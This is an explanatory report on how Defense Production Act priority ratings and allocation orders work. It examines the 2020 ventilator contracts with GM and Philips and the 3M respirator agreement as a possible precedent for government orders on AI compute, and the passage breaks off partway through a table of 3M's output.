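# Defense Production Act Orders During COVID-19 as a Precedent for AI Compute

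## How priority and allocation orders work

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense, a term that now covers emergency preparedness. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders and, where that is not enough, control how companies distribute or use scarce goods, services and facilities. The armed forces use Title I daily. In 2020 and 2021, federal officials also used it with makers of ventilators and respirators, meat plants, and suppliers for the COVID-19 vaccines. In 2026, officials threatened, or reportedly considered, using the Act against AI companies. That makes the pandemic orders a possible precedent for compute, the processing capacity (mostly AI chips in data centers) that trains and runs AI models. How relevant that precedent is depends first on what the orders can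 legally do.

### The power and who holds it

Congress passed the DPA at the start of the Korean War and modeled it on the War Powers Acts of World War II. Four of its seven original titles let the President requisition property, set wage and price ceilings, force settlements of labor disputes and control credit, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service study (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). Congress let those four titles lapse in 1953. Title I survived, along with Title III (money to expand production) and Title VII (definitions and general provisions), though most of the remaining provisions expire unless Congress renews them.

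Section 101(a), the core of Title I, gives the President two powers. First, he may require that contracts or orders he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any others, and he may compel any person he finds capable of performing such an order to accept it. ("Person" includes corporations, partnerships and state and local governments.) Second, he may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems necessary or appropriate for the same purpose. Unlike the first power, the second does not require a buyer and a contract.

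Priority and allocation orders both depend on the meaning of "national defense". In 1950 the term covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Congress has since widened it, adding homeland security as late as 2009. As Neenan and Nicastro explain, it now includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. Title VI covers measures to prepare for hazards to civilians, reduce their effects or deal with the resulting emergencies, whether or not an enemy is involved. Officials have used Title I of the Defense Production Act to get natural gas to utilities facing blackouts in 2001 and to speed disaster relief to Puerto Rico in 2017. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin 2025) also cites the infant formula shortage of 2022.

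In ordinary times cabinet departments hold the power, and Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides it among them by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) for health resources, Transportation for civil transportation, and Defense for water. Commerce is responsible for everything else, including semiconductors. An agency can use the power only for a program that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to national defense. Fifty programs had that approval in March 2025.

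Each department needs its own rules for priority and allocation orders. Commerce's Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) is the oldest and most used, and HHS's Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS) is a close copy. One purchase can fall under two departments' rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) gives the example of a contract for civil transportation that also needs spare tires, which are an industrial resource under Commerce's rules.

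A President can issue an executive order to change which agencies hold Title I powers. On March 18, 2020, President Trump's Executive Order 13909 delegated those powers to the Secretary of HHS for all health and medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19, including control over their distribution in the civilian market. Nine days later, Executive Order 13911 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the same powers over the same resources.

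### One rated order, step by step

A rated order is a contract or order with a priority rating. Suppose that a flood has cut the power to several hospitals, and that on Monday, March 1, a federal agency orders 200 mobile generators for delivery by April 30. Under Commerce's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the order needs four elements to be valid:

- A rating, such as DO-N1. The letters DO give the level of priority. N1 identifies the program, here federal emergency preparedness and response, and confers no priority of its own.
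- A specific delivery date. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count.
- The signature of someone with authority to place rated orders.
- A statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the DPAS regulation.

An agency can also add a rating to an existing contract, and the supplier must then give the order preference from the day it receives the change.

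The generator maker now has to answer, normally within 15 working days for a DO order (here, by March 22) or 10 working days for a higher-level DX order (by March 15). If the agency adds a sentence stating that the order serves emergency preparedness, it can demand an answer in as little as six hours if the hazard has already struck, or 12 hours if it is imminent. These limits don't apply to the delivery date, and no rating can make a factory deliver what it physically cannot produce in time.

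The company must normally say yes. A full order book is no excuse if ordinary customers fill it. A supplier that cannot meet the date even after pushing unrated work aside must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can manage. It must do the same if a new DO order would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted. Beyond this, and unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier may refuse in five situations:

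- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the supplier does not sell or a service it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in that time, whichever is greater.
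- The buyer, if it is anyone other than the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would violate another DPA order or regulation from Commerce.

Once the generator maker accepts, it has to pass the rating on. This duty is known as flow-down, and every firm that needs parts or services for the order must use the same rating with its own suppliers, with all four elements and, in an emergency, the same time limit for an answer. In the invented example the chain might run like this:

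| Date | Buyer | Supplier | Goods | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Federal agency | Generator maker | 200 generators | April 30 |
| March 2 | Generator maker | Control-panel maker | 200 panels | April 9 |
| March 3 | Control-panel maker | Circuit-board maker | 200 boards | March 26 |
| March 4 | Circuit-board maker | Chip maker | 1,600 chips | March 15 |

By Thursday the chip maker, three tiers below the company that signed the government contract, has a rated order for perhaps $20,000 worth of chips. The rules make the rating optional on orders below $125,000 or half the federal simplified acquisition threshold, whichever is greater, so the board maker could have left it off if the chips would have come on time anyway. Suppose they would not have, and the chip maker has 1,600 of the right chips boxed for a car-parts company. A supplier has to rearrange its schedule only when it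 cannot otherwise meet the rated date. If the chip maker's next batch will be ready by March 12, the car-parts company loses nothing. If the next batch comes on March 29, the boxed chips go to the board maker and the car-parts company waits. The delay or loss that other customers suffer when a rated order goes first is called displacement.

A firm that cannot buy parts in time to fill a rated order must use its own inventory. It may then replenish that inventory with a rated DO order placed within 90 days. Nobody may place a rated order for raw copper, sand, gravel or scrap without an official action by Commerce.

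In practice, ratings do not always pass down a supply chain as smoothly as the table suggests. *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports that officials from HHS and the Department of Defense said their program offices and suppliers do not always understand how a rating applies down the chain. An industry association told GAO that some ratings never reached the lower tiers, in part because vendors did not know they had to pass them on. The formal deadlines can also add up. If the agency in the example had left out the emergency sentence and each of the four firms had used its full 15 working days before placing the next order, the chip maker would not have answered for 12 weeks.

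### When rated orders collide

A DO order takes priority over unrated orders, and a DX order takes priority over both. Few programs carry a DX rating, so most conflicts between rated orders are between two DO orders.

Suppose the chip maker receives a second rated order on March 8, a DO-A7 order for military radar chips due on March 12. If filling it would delay the generator chips, the chip maker must refuse that date and offer a later one, because it has already accepted the generator order at the same priority level. If it has room for both orders and accepts them, but a machine then breaks down, it must fill the one with the earlier delivery date first, which is the radar order. The dates on which it received the orders matter only if both are due on the same day. If the radar order were rated DX, the chip maker would have to accept it even if that delayed the generator order. It must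 immediately notify whichever customer has to wait, giving reasons and a new date.

If the supplier cannot settle a conflict under these rules, it should ask Commerce for "special priorities assistance". Commerce can issue a directive that takes preference even over DX orders.

Priority ratings determine which orders a supplier fills first, so they help little when every order has one. HHS officials told GAO that during the pandemic, more than ten companies with priority ratings were trying to obtain meltblown fabric, the filter material in N95 respirators, at the same time. In the spring of 2020, the agencies involved began meeting before placing new ratings to discuss how they would affect suppliers.

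### Penalties, and how routine ratings are

Willfully violating an order is a crime. For orders from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies*. The government can also ask a court for an injunction that forces compliance. Congress set the fine in 1950, and FEMA told Congress in November 2024 that it was probably too low to deter anyone and should rise to $100,000. Even that would be small next to a large company's contracts, so the injunction and the threat of prosecution probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

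For most suppliers, a rating is a standard contract clause. GAO counted more than 2.5 million rated orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, and the Department of Defense placed 84 percent of them. The department rates all its procurement contracts, and its figure of 2.1 million is a rough estimate that officials based on the number of prime contracts it awarded. The Department of Energy placed 412,204, all but four of them through the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. The other three departments in the count placed 1,631, even though the period includes the whole pandemic. Homeland Security placed 1,536 of these, HHS 82 and Commerce 13.

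The large number of rated orders therefore mostly reflects how many defense contracts contain the rating clause. It is a poor guide to how often a rating delayed another customer's order, and no official count of those delays exists. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies can generally track when they place a rating but do not know whether a company had to reschedule its unrated orders to meet it.

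### Allocation orders

The second power in section 101 is much rarer. An allocation order controls how scarce materials, services or facilities are distributed or used, beyond the queue for a single contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, Commerce may use one only when ratings cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on ratings would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and it may not ration goods at the retail level. There are three types:

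- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or facility capacity in anticipation of rated orders. Commerce could, for instance, tell a chip maker to keep a fifth of its April capacity free for orders that no agency has yet placed.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it. It can halt or cut production of an item, prohibit the use of particular materials, services or facilities, or divert them from one purpose to another.
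- An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use.

HRPAS has the same three types of allocation orders as Commerce's DPAS. Every allocation order needs specific start and end dates. Commerce can address an order to a named company or publish it in the Federal Register to bind a whole class of companies. A recipient that cannot comply in full must explain why and comply as far as it can.

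An allocation order requires more government paperwork than a rating. Commerce must first write a plan that includes the written national defense determination, the sources it will draw on, the percentages or quantities for each purpose, the effect on the civilian market and any steps to reduce that effect. Relying on a government report that covered the years to 2017, Neenan and Nicastro noted that no President had taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War. GAO found one in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, an April 2020 order on scarce medical supplies. FEMA officials called it an anomaly and the first to cover finished products, since earlier orders had dealt with raw materials.

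The government must meet an extra test to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Section 101(b) requires the President to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for it without disrupting its normal civilian distribution so significantly that it creates "appreciable hardship". Under Commerce's rules, the Secretary makes these findings in writing and sends them through two White House advisers for the President's approval.

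This limit concerns only control of *general distribution* in the civilian market, and it is hard to see how a single rated order, or a directive to one company about its own plant, would amount to that. Some summaries nonetheless treat it as a general bar on using Title I in the civilian market, and even the editorial note in the U.S. Code on the 1953 amendment describes Congress as having generally discontinued the authority there, apart from special cases. The limit also refers to "a material", while section 101(a) lists materials, services and facilities separately, so on a literal reading control of a service might not require the findings. Executive Order 13909 blurs that distinction by referring to control of "such materials (including applicable services)". The test did not slow the government down in March 2020, when President Trump made the finding for protective equipment, ventilators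 and other health resources in a single sentence of that order.

### What the orders cannot do, and who bears the cost

The priority power covers contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment". Commerce's flow-down rule repeats this exception, so a contractor can use a rating to obtain services from another firm but not to hire a person. The exception appears in the priority clause of section 101(a) but not in the allocation clause, which matters for any plan to redirect a company's engineers.

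Title I gives no general power over prices or wages. Neenan and Nicastro note that the government could impose such controls only with a joint resolution of Congress. Under the rules, a supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. It may, however, refuse a rated order from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of payment. A rated order is therefore a sale at roughly the normal price, and any loss to the supplier comes from damaged relations with the customers whose orders it had to delay.

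A firm may not use a rating to get goods earlier, or in larger quantities, than it needs, and it must have specific authority to rate orders for production equipment or for items to expand its plant.

Under Section 707, a company is not liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with a rating, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later holds it invalid. In the example, the car-parts company could not recover damages from the chip maker for the late delivery and would bear the loss itself.

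According to Neenan and Nicastro, this protection does not give a contractor blanket immunity from claims by injured third parties, and a company that pays such claims cannot assume that the government will reimburse it. They cite *Hercules v. United States* (1996), in which the Supreme Court ruled against makers of the herbicide Agent Orange who sought to recover from the government what they had paid to settle veterans' claims.

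Title III uses purchases, loans and subsidies to encourage companies to create capacity, whereas Title I mostly redirects the capacity they already have. Title III is slower to start because the President must first determine that the money will avert a shortfall, and Congress must appropriate the funds. Defense officials told GAO that the determination takes six to twelve months, although the President can waive it in an emergency. Over the seven years in which agencies placed their 2.5 million ratings, they made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion. Demand can also fall after the new capacity is built. One company that had used Title III money to make more swabs for COVID-19 tests closed a manufacturing site in late 2023, after demand had collapsed.

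## General Motors and the ventilator contracts

On April 8, 2020, HHS announced its first ventilator contract with a priority rating, under which General Motors (GM) would deliver 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million. GM was to build them with Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer near Seattle. Twelve days earlier, President Trump had accused GM of wasting time and invoked the DPA against it. But GM and Ventec had started work more than a week before Trump acted, and the government was responsible for most of the delay. The contract is therefore not proof that Title I can turn a carmaker into a medical supplier in under two weeks.

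### From emergency to contract

The dates of government actions below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and the delivery dates from General Motors (2020).

| Date (2020) | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | HHS declares a public health emergency | – |
| March 18 | Trump signs Executive Order 13909, giving HHS Title I powers over health resources | 47 |
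| March 21 | HHS asks manufacturers for information about ventilators | 3 |
| March 27 | Trump signs the memorandum on GM | 6 |
| April 8 | HHS announces the rated contract with GM | 12 |
| By April 18 | GM and Ventec make their first deliveries | 10 |
| June 1 | First 6,132 ventilators due | 44 |
| August 31 | GM delivers the 30,000th ventilator, on the contract's deadline | 91 |

The announcement came 68 days after the emergency declaration, and 50 of those days passed before HHS asked manufacturers what they could make. On March 18, Trump said his administration was ordering "thousands and thousands" of ventilators, but it had placed no orders, according to Michigan Public's *FEMA Hadn't Ordered Ventilators. Manufacturers Forged Ahead Anyway* (2020). HHS had moved faster on face masks, announcing in late February that it would buy hundreds of millions, partly to assure manufacturers that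 they would not be left with unsold stock. Ventilator makers wanted the same assurance. Jon Rennert, chief executive of Zoll Medical, pointed out that aircraft makers in World War II knew the government would buy their planes. HHS could have given ventilator makers that assurance in February with an ordinary purchase order, without using Title I.

HHS announced the GM contract on April 8, but the government may have committed itself earlier. Ventec said on March 31 that it had a "commitment" on ventilator production. An April 4 article from IndyCar (2020), the racing series for which GM's Chevrolet brand makes engines, described the 30,000 machines as already under contract. GM says it completed the order in 154 days, and counting back from August 31 gives March 30. *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*, a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, also dates the first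 of the department's ten ventilator contracts to March 30, although that contract may have been with another company. If it was GM's, the government committed itself only three days after the memorandum.

In a November 2020 audit, GAO listed the GM award under a later date, May 4, at $476.1 million, but warned that it could not verify every date. The inspector general found that the HHS office in charge had not always reported its contract data accurately.

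HHS described the GM deal as its first rated contract of the pandemic for any product. But GAO's list includes rated contracts for respirators with award dates as early as March 26, the day before the GM memorandum. HHS may have added those ratings after signing the contracts, so both accounts may be right.

### What GM and Ventec had already started

GM got into ventilators through a volunteer campaign. Stop the Spread, a nonprofit group that was recruiting business leaders to help with the pandemic, set up calls on March 17 and 18 that brought GM and Ventec together. On March 18, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, also offered the company's help to Larry Kudlow, the White House economic adviser, according to Axios' *Trump's coronavirus pressure on GM seems to be working* (2020). A New York Times account, based on five people who knew GM's plans and reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes what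 happened next:

- March 19: GM manufacturing executives flew to Ventec's headquarters.
- March 20: Ventec showed them how it made its ventilators and which parts it needed. The company normally built about 200 a month and was already trying to reach 1,000. The group concluded that with GM's resources it could build 20,000.
- March 21: GM emailed the specifications to its suppliers and asked who could make the parts in large numbers.
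- March 22: GM's purchasing chief told Barra that suppliers had committed to 95 percent of the parts. Each ventilator needs more than 600.
- March 24: The companies settled the terms. GM would be the contract manufacturer, and Ventec would sell and distribute the machines.

GM picked a parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana, for the assembly line because the plant had the kind of clean room that medical devices require. GM had closed the plant because of the outbreak, so it did not have to delay car orders.

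All this happened without a federal order. Ventec was handling the talks with HHS and FEMA, but the government had not said which machine it wanted, how many, or at what price. Officials told the Times that they had trouble working out the two companies' capacity. On March 25, FEMA told the White House that it was still assessing ventilator offers and needed more time.

Two days later, Trump wrote on Twitter that GM had promised 40,000 ventilators "very quickly" and was now offering 6,000 in late April for "top dollar". Just over an hour after his first tweet, GM and Ventec announced that they would build the ventilators in Kokomo, as Transport Topics reported in *Trump Invokes Production Law, Ordering GM to Build Ventilators* (2020). Trump signed the memorandum that day.

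### What the order added

The one operative sentence of Trump's *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020) directed the Secretary of HHS to use all his authority under the Act to require GM to "accept, perform, and prioritize" contracts for as many ventilators as the Secretary thought appropriate. The memorandum contains no quantity, price or delivery date. It is addressed to the Secretary, so GM had nothing to comply with until HHS placed an order. The memorandum did save time inside the government. FEMA officials told GAO that other requests to use the Act went through a review by three bodies, ending with the White House Coronavirus Task Force, while presidential memoranda approved the ventilator orders directly.

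The contract supplied the missing terms, including a firm federal order to GM and Ventec for 30,000 ventilators. Its delivery schedule was slower than the offer that had angered Trump. He had complained about getting only 6,000 ventilators in late April, and the contract required 6,132 by June 1, about five weeks later. According to IndyCar's article, published before HHS announced the contract, GM planned more than 600 machines in April, almost half the order by the end of June and the rest by the end of August. HHS's final deadline therefore matched GM's existing plan.

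The government paid about $16,300 per ventilator. A distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*. The price was therefore roughly the going rate, as is usual for a rated order, and GM said it would only cover its costs.

The rating should have helped most with getting parts, since Ventec and GM could pass it on to their suppliers. HHS Secretary Alex Azar argued that contracts under the Act helped manufacturers get supplies (Michigan Public, 2020). But suppliers had committed to nearly all the parts 17 days before the announcement. The rating may still have secured some of the last 5 percent, or protected GM's parts from rival ventilator makers who were buying at the same time. Neither HHS nor GM has published an example of a part that arrived sooner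 because of the rating.

A normal rating did not address some of the bottlenecks. GM and Ventec needed 141 test systems within five weeks from Velentium, an engineering company in Houston, and GM often chartered private jets to fly them to Kokomo. A manager on the project told BioPharma Dive that parts for the test systems were needed even more urgently than parts for the ventilators. Because the systems were production equipment, the ventilator rating would not have covered them automatically. A rating also could not make up for inexperience. The line finished at most two machines on its first day because the assemblers were learning the work and some suppliers had never made the components before.

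### Did the order force GM to act?

According to Trump, it did. In a White House statement on March 27, he called the negotiations with GM "productive" but said that the virus was too urgent for contracting to run its normal course and that "GM was wasting time." The timing gives his account some support, since GM had no federal contract when he signed the memorandum and had one 12 days later.

The dates better support the view that the order formalized work already under way. GM had commitments for 95 percent of the parts five days before the memorandum, and it had chosen the plant and agreed terms with Ventec. According to The Drive (2020), a GM spokesman said the order did not change the company's previously announced plans. Fortune (2020) quoted Kaitlin Wowak, a management professor, who called the company's pace "lightning-fast". Just after the memorandum, the Times reported that the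 companies expected to start production in three weeks and ship before the end of April. They shipped by April 18. On March 29, before a contract was announced or the assembly line was installed, Trump said that GM was "doing a fantastic job".

The order probably did more to hurry the government than General Motors. FEMA was asking for more time on March 25, but Ventec had the government's commitment by March 31.

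GM and Ventec would probably have built ventilators on much the same schedule without the memorandum, because people familiar with their plans told the Times that they intended to go ahead even if the federal government declined to buy. But the machines might have gone to different buyers. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York complained on March 31 that federal buyers were bidding against the states for a limited supply. The contract secured 30,000 machines for HHS. The Pentagon had similarly activated an emergency supply contract with Zoll on March 26. Zoll had already begun to raise its output 25-fold, so the military's order redirected ventilators that the company was going to make anyway.

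Trump's attack on GM may also have influenced other companies. In *Defense Production Act: What It Is And How it Can Fight Coronavirus* (2020), Thomas Spoehr of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the White House had made an example of GM and that other firms would not want to be next. But a person familiar with Stop the Spread told the Times that several executives who had been willing to help backed away for fear of becoming targets as Barra had. The Times account relies on one anonymous source, but Spoehr named no company that moved faster because of the threat.

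### Philips and the other manufacturers

On April 2, Trump signed another memorandum, covering ventilator production by General Electric (GE), Hill-Rom, Medtronic, ResMed, Philips and Vyaire. Spoehr read it as an instruction to speed up the supply of components. That would have been a change of course, because Michigan Public had reported the day before that Trump had declined to use the Act on the supply chain, which it called the major bottleneck. HHS announced a rated contract with Philips on April 8. On April 13 it announced contracts with the other five companies for 31,416 more ventilators, at a total of $533.2 million. The American Hospital Association's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE* reports that later that week HHS announced a larger deal with GE, which had partnered with Ford, for 50,000 simpler ventilators by July 13.

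The Philips contract was the largest by value, at $646.7 million for 43,000 ventilators, with the first 2,500 due by the end of May and the rest by December. Philips already owed the government ventilators from an earlier order. HHS had paid the company under a 2014 contract to design a low-cost model and had ordered 10,000 of them in September 2019 at $3,280 each, with the first 2,500 due in June 2020.

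On January 21, 2020, the day officials announced the first US case of COVID-19, Philips offered to speed up those deliveries. HHS took six weeks to reply, according to the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff. On March 11, HHS signed a contract change that removed every interim deadline and left only a final one, in September 2022. A week later, Executive Order 13909 gave HHS the power to put a priority rating on that contract. By then a rating would have achieved little, because the final deadline was two and a half years away. HHS would first have had to negotiate or impose an earlier one.

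Instead, White House officials led by Peter Navarro, the President's trade adviser, negotiated the April contract for a more expensive model at about $15,000 each. The subcommittee's staff called the two models "functionally identical" and put the possible waste at up to $504 million, the price difference multiplied by 43,000 ventilators. They also found that no other American buyer had paid more for the more expensive model, and some small buyers had paid as little as $9,327.

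The company and the subcommittee's Republicans rejected this reading. Philips told ProPublica, whose reporting had prompted the investigation, that the list price was $21,000 and that the contract price reflected the higher cost of fast delivery. Two Republican members told Fox News that the list price was $17,333, discounted to $12,133, and that stands, filters and other accessories brought the package to $15,000. The dispute matters for Title I because a supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. If the staff report is right, HHS arguably paid a price that the priority rules forbid. Philips would argue that a rushed order for 43,000 packages is not comparable with a hospital's purchase of one machine.

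On August 31, Philips (2020) announced that HHS was ending the contract after 12,300 ventilators, 29 percent of the order. By the staff report's method, that would cut the overpayment to about $144 million, before any cancellation settlement. HHS reduced two other contracts at the same time, as Bloomberg Law reported in *U.S. Prematurely Cancels Ventilator Contracts with Three Makers* (2020).

| Company | Ventilators ordered | Contract value | Delivered |
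|---|---|---|---|
| GM with Ventec | 30,000 | $489.4 million | All, by August 31 |
| GE with Ford | 50,000 | $336 million | All, by September 1 |
| Philips | 43,000 | $646.7 million | 12,300 |
| Vyaire | 22,000 | $407.9 million | No more than 4,000 |
| Hamilton Medical | 25,574 | $552 million | No more than 4,518 |

Hamilton's contract is not on GAO's list of rated contracts, so HHS cut both rated and unrated orders. The department said that the national stockpile had reached its maximum capacity and that it was balancing the stockpile's needs against commercial demand for ventilators. A Philips spokesman said the company had received no "formal reason". Falling demand is more likely than price to have been the main cause, because HHS also ended the Vyaire and Hamilton orders and took all 30,000 of GM's machines at a higher unit price than Philips's. Price may still have played a part in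 the Philips decision, since HHS had that deal under internal investigation and legal review.

A priority rating does not protect the government from the cost of ordering too much. Two weeks after the cancellations, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2020) wrote to Azar about the settlements that agencies sometimes negotiate when they end contracts early. Philips, HHS and the White House had all declined to tell ProPublica whether the company would receive a termination fee.

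### How much the government bought

In a November 2020 audit, the fullest count of these orders, GAO found 43 contracts and agreements for medical supplies between March and September 2020, with an initial value of about $3.9 billion. Agencies put priority ratings on 25 of them, worth about $3.3 billion, and used the other 18 to pay companies to expand production. HHS placed 19 of the ratings and FEMA placed six. Nine of the rated contracts, worth $2.3 billion, were for ventilators, and most of the rest were for respirators.

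GAO's count is incomplete because it leaves out vaccines and drugs, as well as four more actions that HHS had not supplied documents to confirm. The main federal procurement database had no field for priority ratings, and only four of the 25 rated contracts mentioned their rating there.

The nine ventilator contracts originally covered 180,906 machines. Companies delivered at most about 132,000 of these, or 73 percent, because Philips's contract ended 30,700 machines short and Vyaire's at least 18,000 short. Officials nonetheless told GAO that companies had delivered nearly all of the machines by September 2020, and the audit's summary repeats the claim. In the body of the audit, an HHS official said only that companies had delivered "the majority", and GAO notes that HHS had reduced two contracts without supplying the new quantities. HHS also gave GAO no detailed delivery data, so the audit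 does not show whether GM met its June 1 milestone.

### Deliveries and hospital need

COVID-19 hospitalizations in the United States first peaked in April 2020. GM planned to ship just over 600 ventilators that month, 2 percent of its order, and Philips's first 2,500 were not due until the end of May. Hospitals therefore received almost no ventilators from these two contracts during the first peak.

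Ventilators were arriving in large numbers by the next peak, in July. But when deliveries to the stockpile picked up in early summer, most doctors were reserving the machines for the most critically ill patients, because so many patients on them had died, according to *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The AP had calculated in May that the government had ordered nearly 200,000 ventilators for delivery by the end of the year, roughly twice what experts then thought the country would need.

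Most of the ventilators delivered went into storage. The national stockpile had about 16,660 ventilators ready to deploy in March 2020 and nearly 120,000 at the start of September, an increase of about 103,000. HHS's total includes any machines that hospitals had borrowed and returned, so 103,000 is only a rough estimate of the number bought and still unused. The larger wave of hospitalizations that peaked in January 2021 was the only one of the three waves to come after the full stockpile was in place.

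## 3M's N95 respirators and the limits on exports

Six days after he invoked the DPA against GM, Trump invoked it against 3M, a manufacturer of N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 percent of airborne particles. Unlike GM, which had to set up a ventilator line in a closed plant, 3M was already one of the few companies that both made and sold N95s in the United States. It had been running its North American supply chain around the clock since February. The dispute was therefore over who should get the respirators. Officials wanted 3M to import more from its Asian plants and stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M increased its imports but continued the exports.

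### From request to agreement

Before issuing the order, on the last weekend of March 2020, the administration asked 3M to bring in more respirators from its plants abroad. Within days, the company had China's permission to send 10 million. The administration also asked 3M to stop shipping American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, according to a statement by the company (3M, 2020).

Trump signed the memorandum on Thursday, April 2. The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company* directed FEMA to use all its authority under the Act to acquire as many N95 respirators as its administrator thought appropriate from "any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate" of 3M. Like the GM memorandum, it set no quantity, price or delivery date. It did not mention exports, and IndustryWeek's *3M Resists White House Request to Stop Mask Exports* noted that Trump never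 explicitly ordered 3M to stop them. Trump wrote on Twitter that night, "We hit 3M hard today," according to Brennan (2020), *3M questions Trump order to halt respirator exports*.

3M replied on Friday, agreeing to put FEMA's orders first but objecting to the export halt. It said that health workers in Canada and Latin America relied on it as a critical supplier. It also said that other countries would probably retaliate with export bans of their own, as some had already done, leaving the United States with fewer respirators than before.

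On April 6, four days after the memorandum, 3M and the administration announced an agreement. 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its plant in China, and would keep supplying Canada and Latin America from the United States. The administration agreed to help remove the export and regulatory restrictions that were obstructing the plan.

It is hard to tell how much of this the memorandum achieved. The request for imports came before Trump signed it, and 3M had not resisted. But the quantity rose from 10 million to 166.5 million in the days after he signed, and public pressure may explain part of the increase, though it failed to stop 3M's exports.

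FEMA announced its rated orders on April 14, 12 days after the memorandum. GM's contract also came 12 days after its memorandum. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* found four orders in federal procurement records, dated April 16, 21 and 28, and noted that the dates did not match FEMA's announcement. GAO lists only three orders in April, the first on April 15, and three more in July and August.

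The first 2 million masks had reached the United States by April 13, according to FEMA's daily briefing *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic* (2020). They were part of a shipment of about 10 million, so they probably came from the batch that China had cleared before Trump signed anything.

### Where the 166.5 million respirators came from

All 166.5 million respirators came from 3M's plants in Asia, so none added to American production. Their arrival depended on the Chinese government at least as much as on FEMA. On January 27, the Shanghai city government sent 3M a "Notice of Expropriating Production Capacity in Emergency", according to a timeline on 3M's *US Public Policy* web page. This gave China a claim on the output of 3M's Chinese plant two months before FEMA had one. A priority rating binds a company under US law, but it cannot make a foreign government let the goods leave, and the same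 problem would arise with AI chips made abroad.

The imports also needed a US regulatory change. On April 3, the Food and Drug Administration authorized emergency use of some Chinese respirators, including KN95s, which meet a Chinese standard similar to the N95 standard.

Deliveries started slowly and then increased. On April 24, a cargo plane from Shanghai landed in Baltimore with more than 4 million respirators, the largest shipment until then. FEMA reported that by April 28, 24 flights in just over a week had brought 21.7 million masks and respirators. 3M had delivered more than 90 million respirators by the end of May and more than 149 million by the end of June. Its deliveries reached 166.5 million in July, slightly late, as FEMA had expected the last of them in June. Later orders brought the total to 228.4 million by October.

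FEMA paid a great deal for fast delivery. GAO lists six FEMA orders to 3M totaling $104.3 million for 228.4 million respirators, or about 46 cents each. The April flights carried about 900,000 respirators each. Flights cost $750,000 to $800,000 on average in Project Airbridge, FEMA's program for flying in medical distributors' supplies. If the 3M flights cost about the same, freight added more than 80 cents to each respirator, nearly twice the price of the product. Air freight probably did more than the priority rating to get the masks to hospitals quickly, since FEMA estimated that it was nine times faster than shipping by sea.

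Many of the imports were also not what the memorandum had asked for. The 228.4 million included N95, KN95 and KN90 models, and a KN90 need only filter 90 percent of particles. 3M warned in *What to know about respirators imported for U.S. FEMA* that some models suited facial features common in Asia and might not fit American users as well. Some had ear loops, which make a tight seal difficult. 3M said that anyone who could not pass a fit test should treat the product as an ordinary face mask, and it recommended the same for the KN90s.

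This may help explain why the shortage continued after the imports arrived. In early September, after all 166.5 million had been delivered, FEMA still had open requests from states, local governments and tribes for 2.7 million medical-grade N95s. It did not expect supply to catch up with demand until January 2021.

Some people in Asia presumably went without respirators as a result of the agreement. It required about 55 million respirators a month, and in April 3M expected its Chinese capacity to rise to 50 million a month, nearly three times the 2019 average. FEMA's orders would have exceeded that capacity, so 3M also drew on plants elsewhere in the region. 3M said that it and the administration had designed the plan to avoid further humanitarian harm in countries fighting the virus, but it did not name the customers whose deliveries would shrink.

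### What raised American output

3M's U.S. production of N95 respirators rose more than fourfold in 2020. The table lists the company's monthly figures alongside the government's actions. The contract dates come from GAO, and the dates of the April rated orders come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Month (2020) | US output of N95s per month | Government action | Total delivered to FEMA from Asia |
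|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | 22 million | – | – |
| January | 26 million | – | – |
| February | 33 million | – | – |
| March | 35 million | HHS rated contract (26th) | – |
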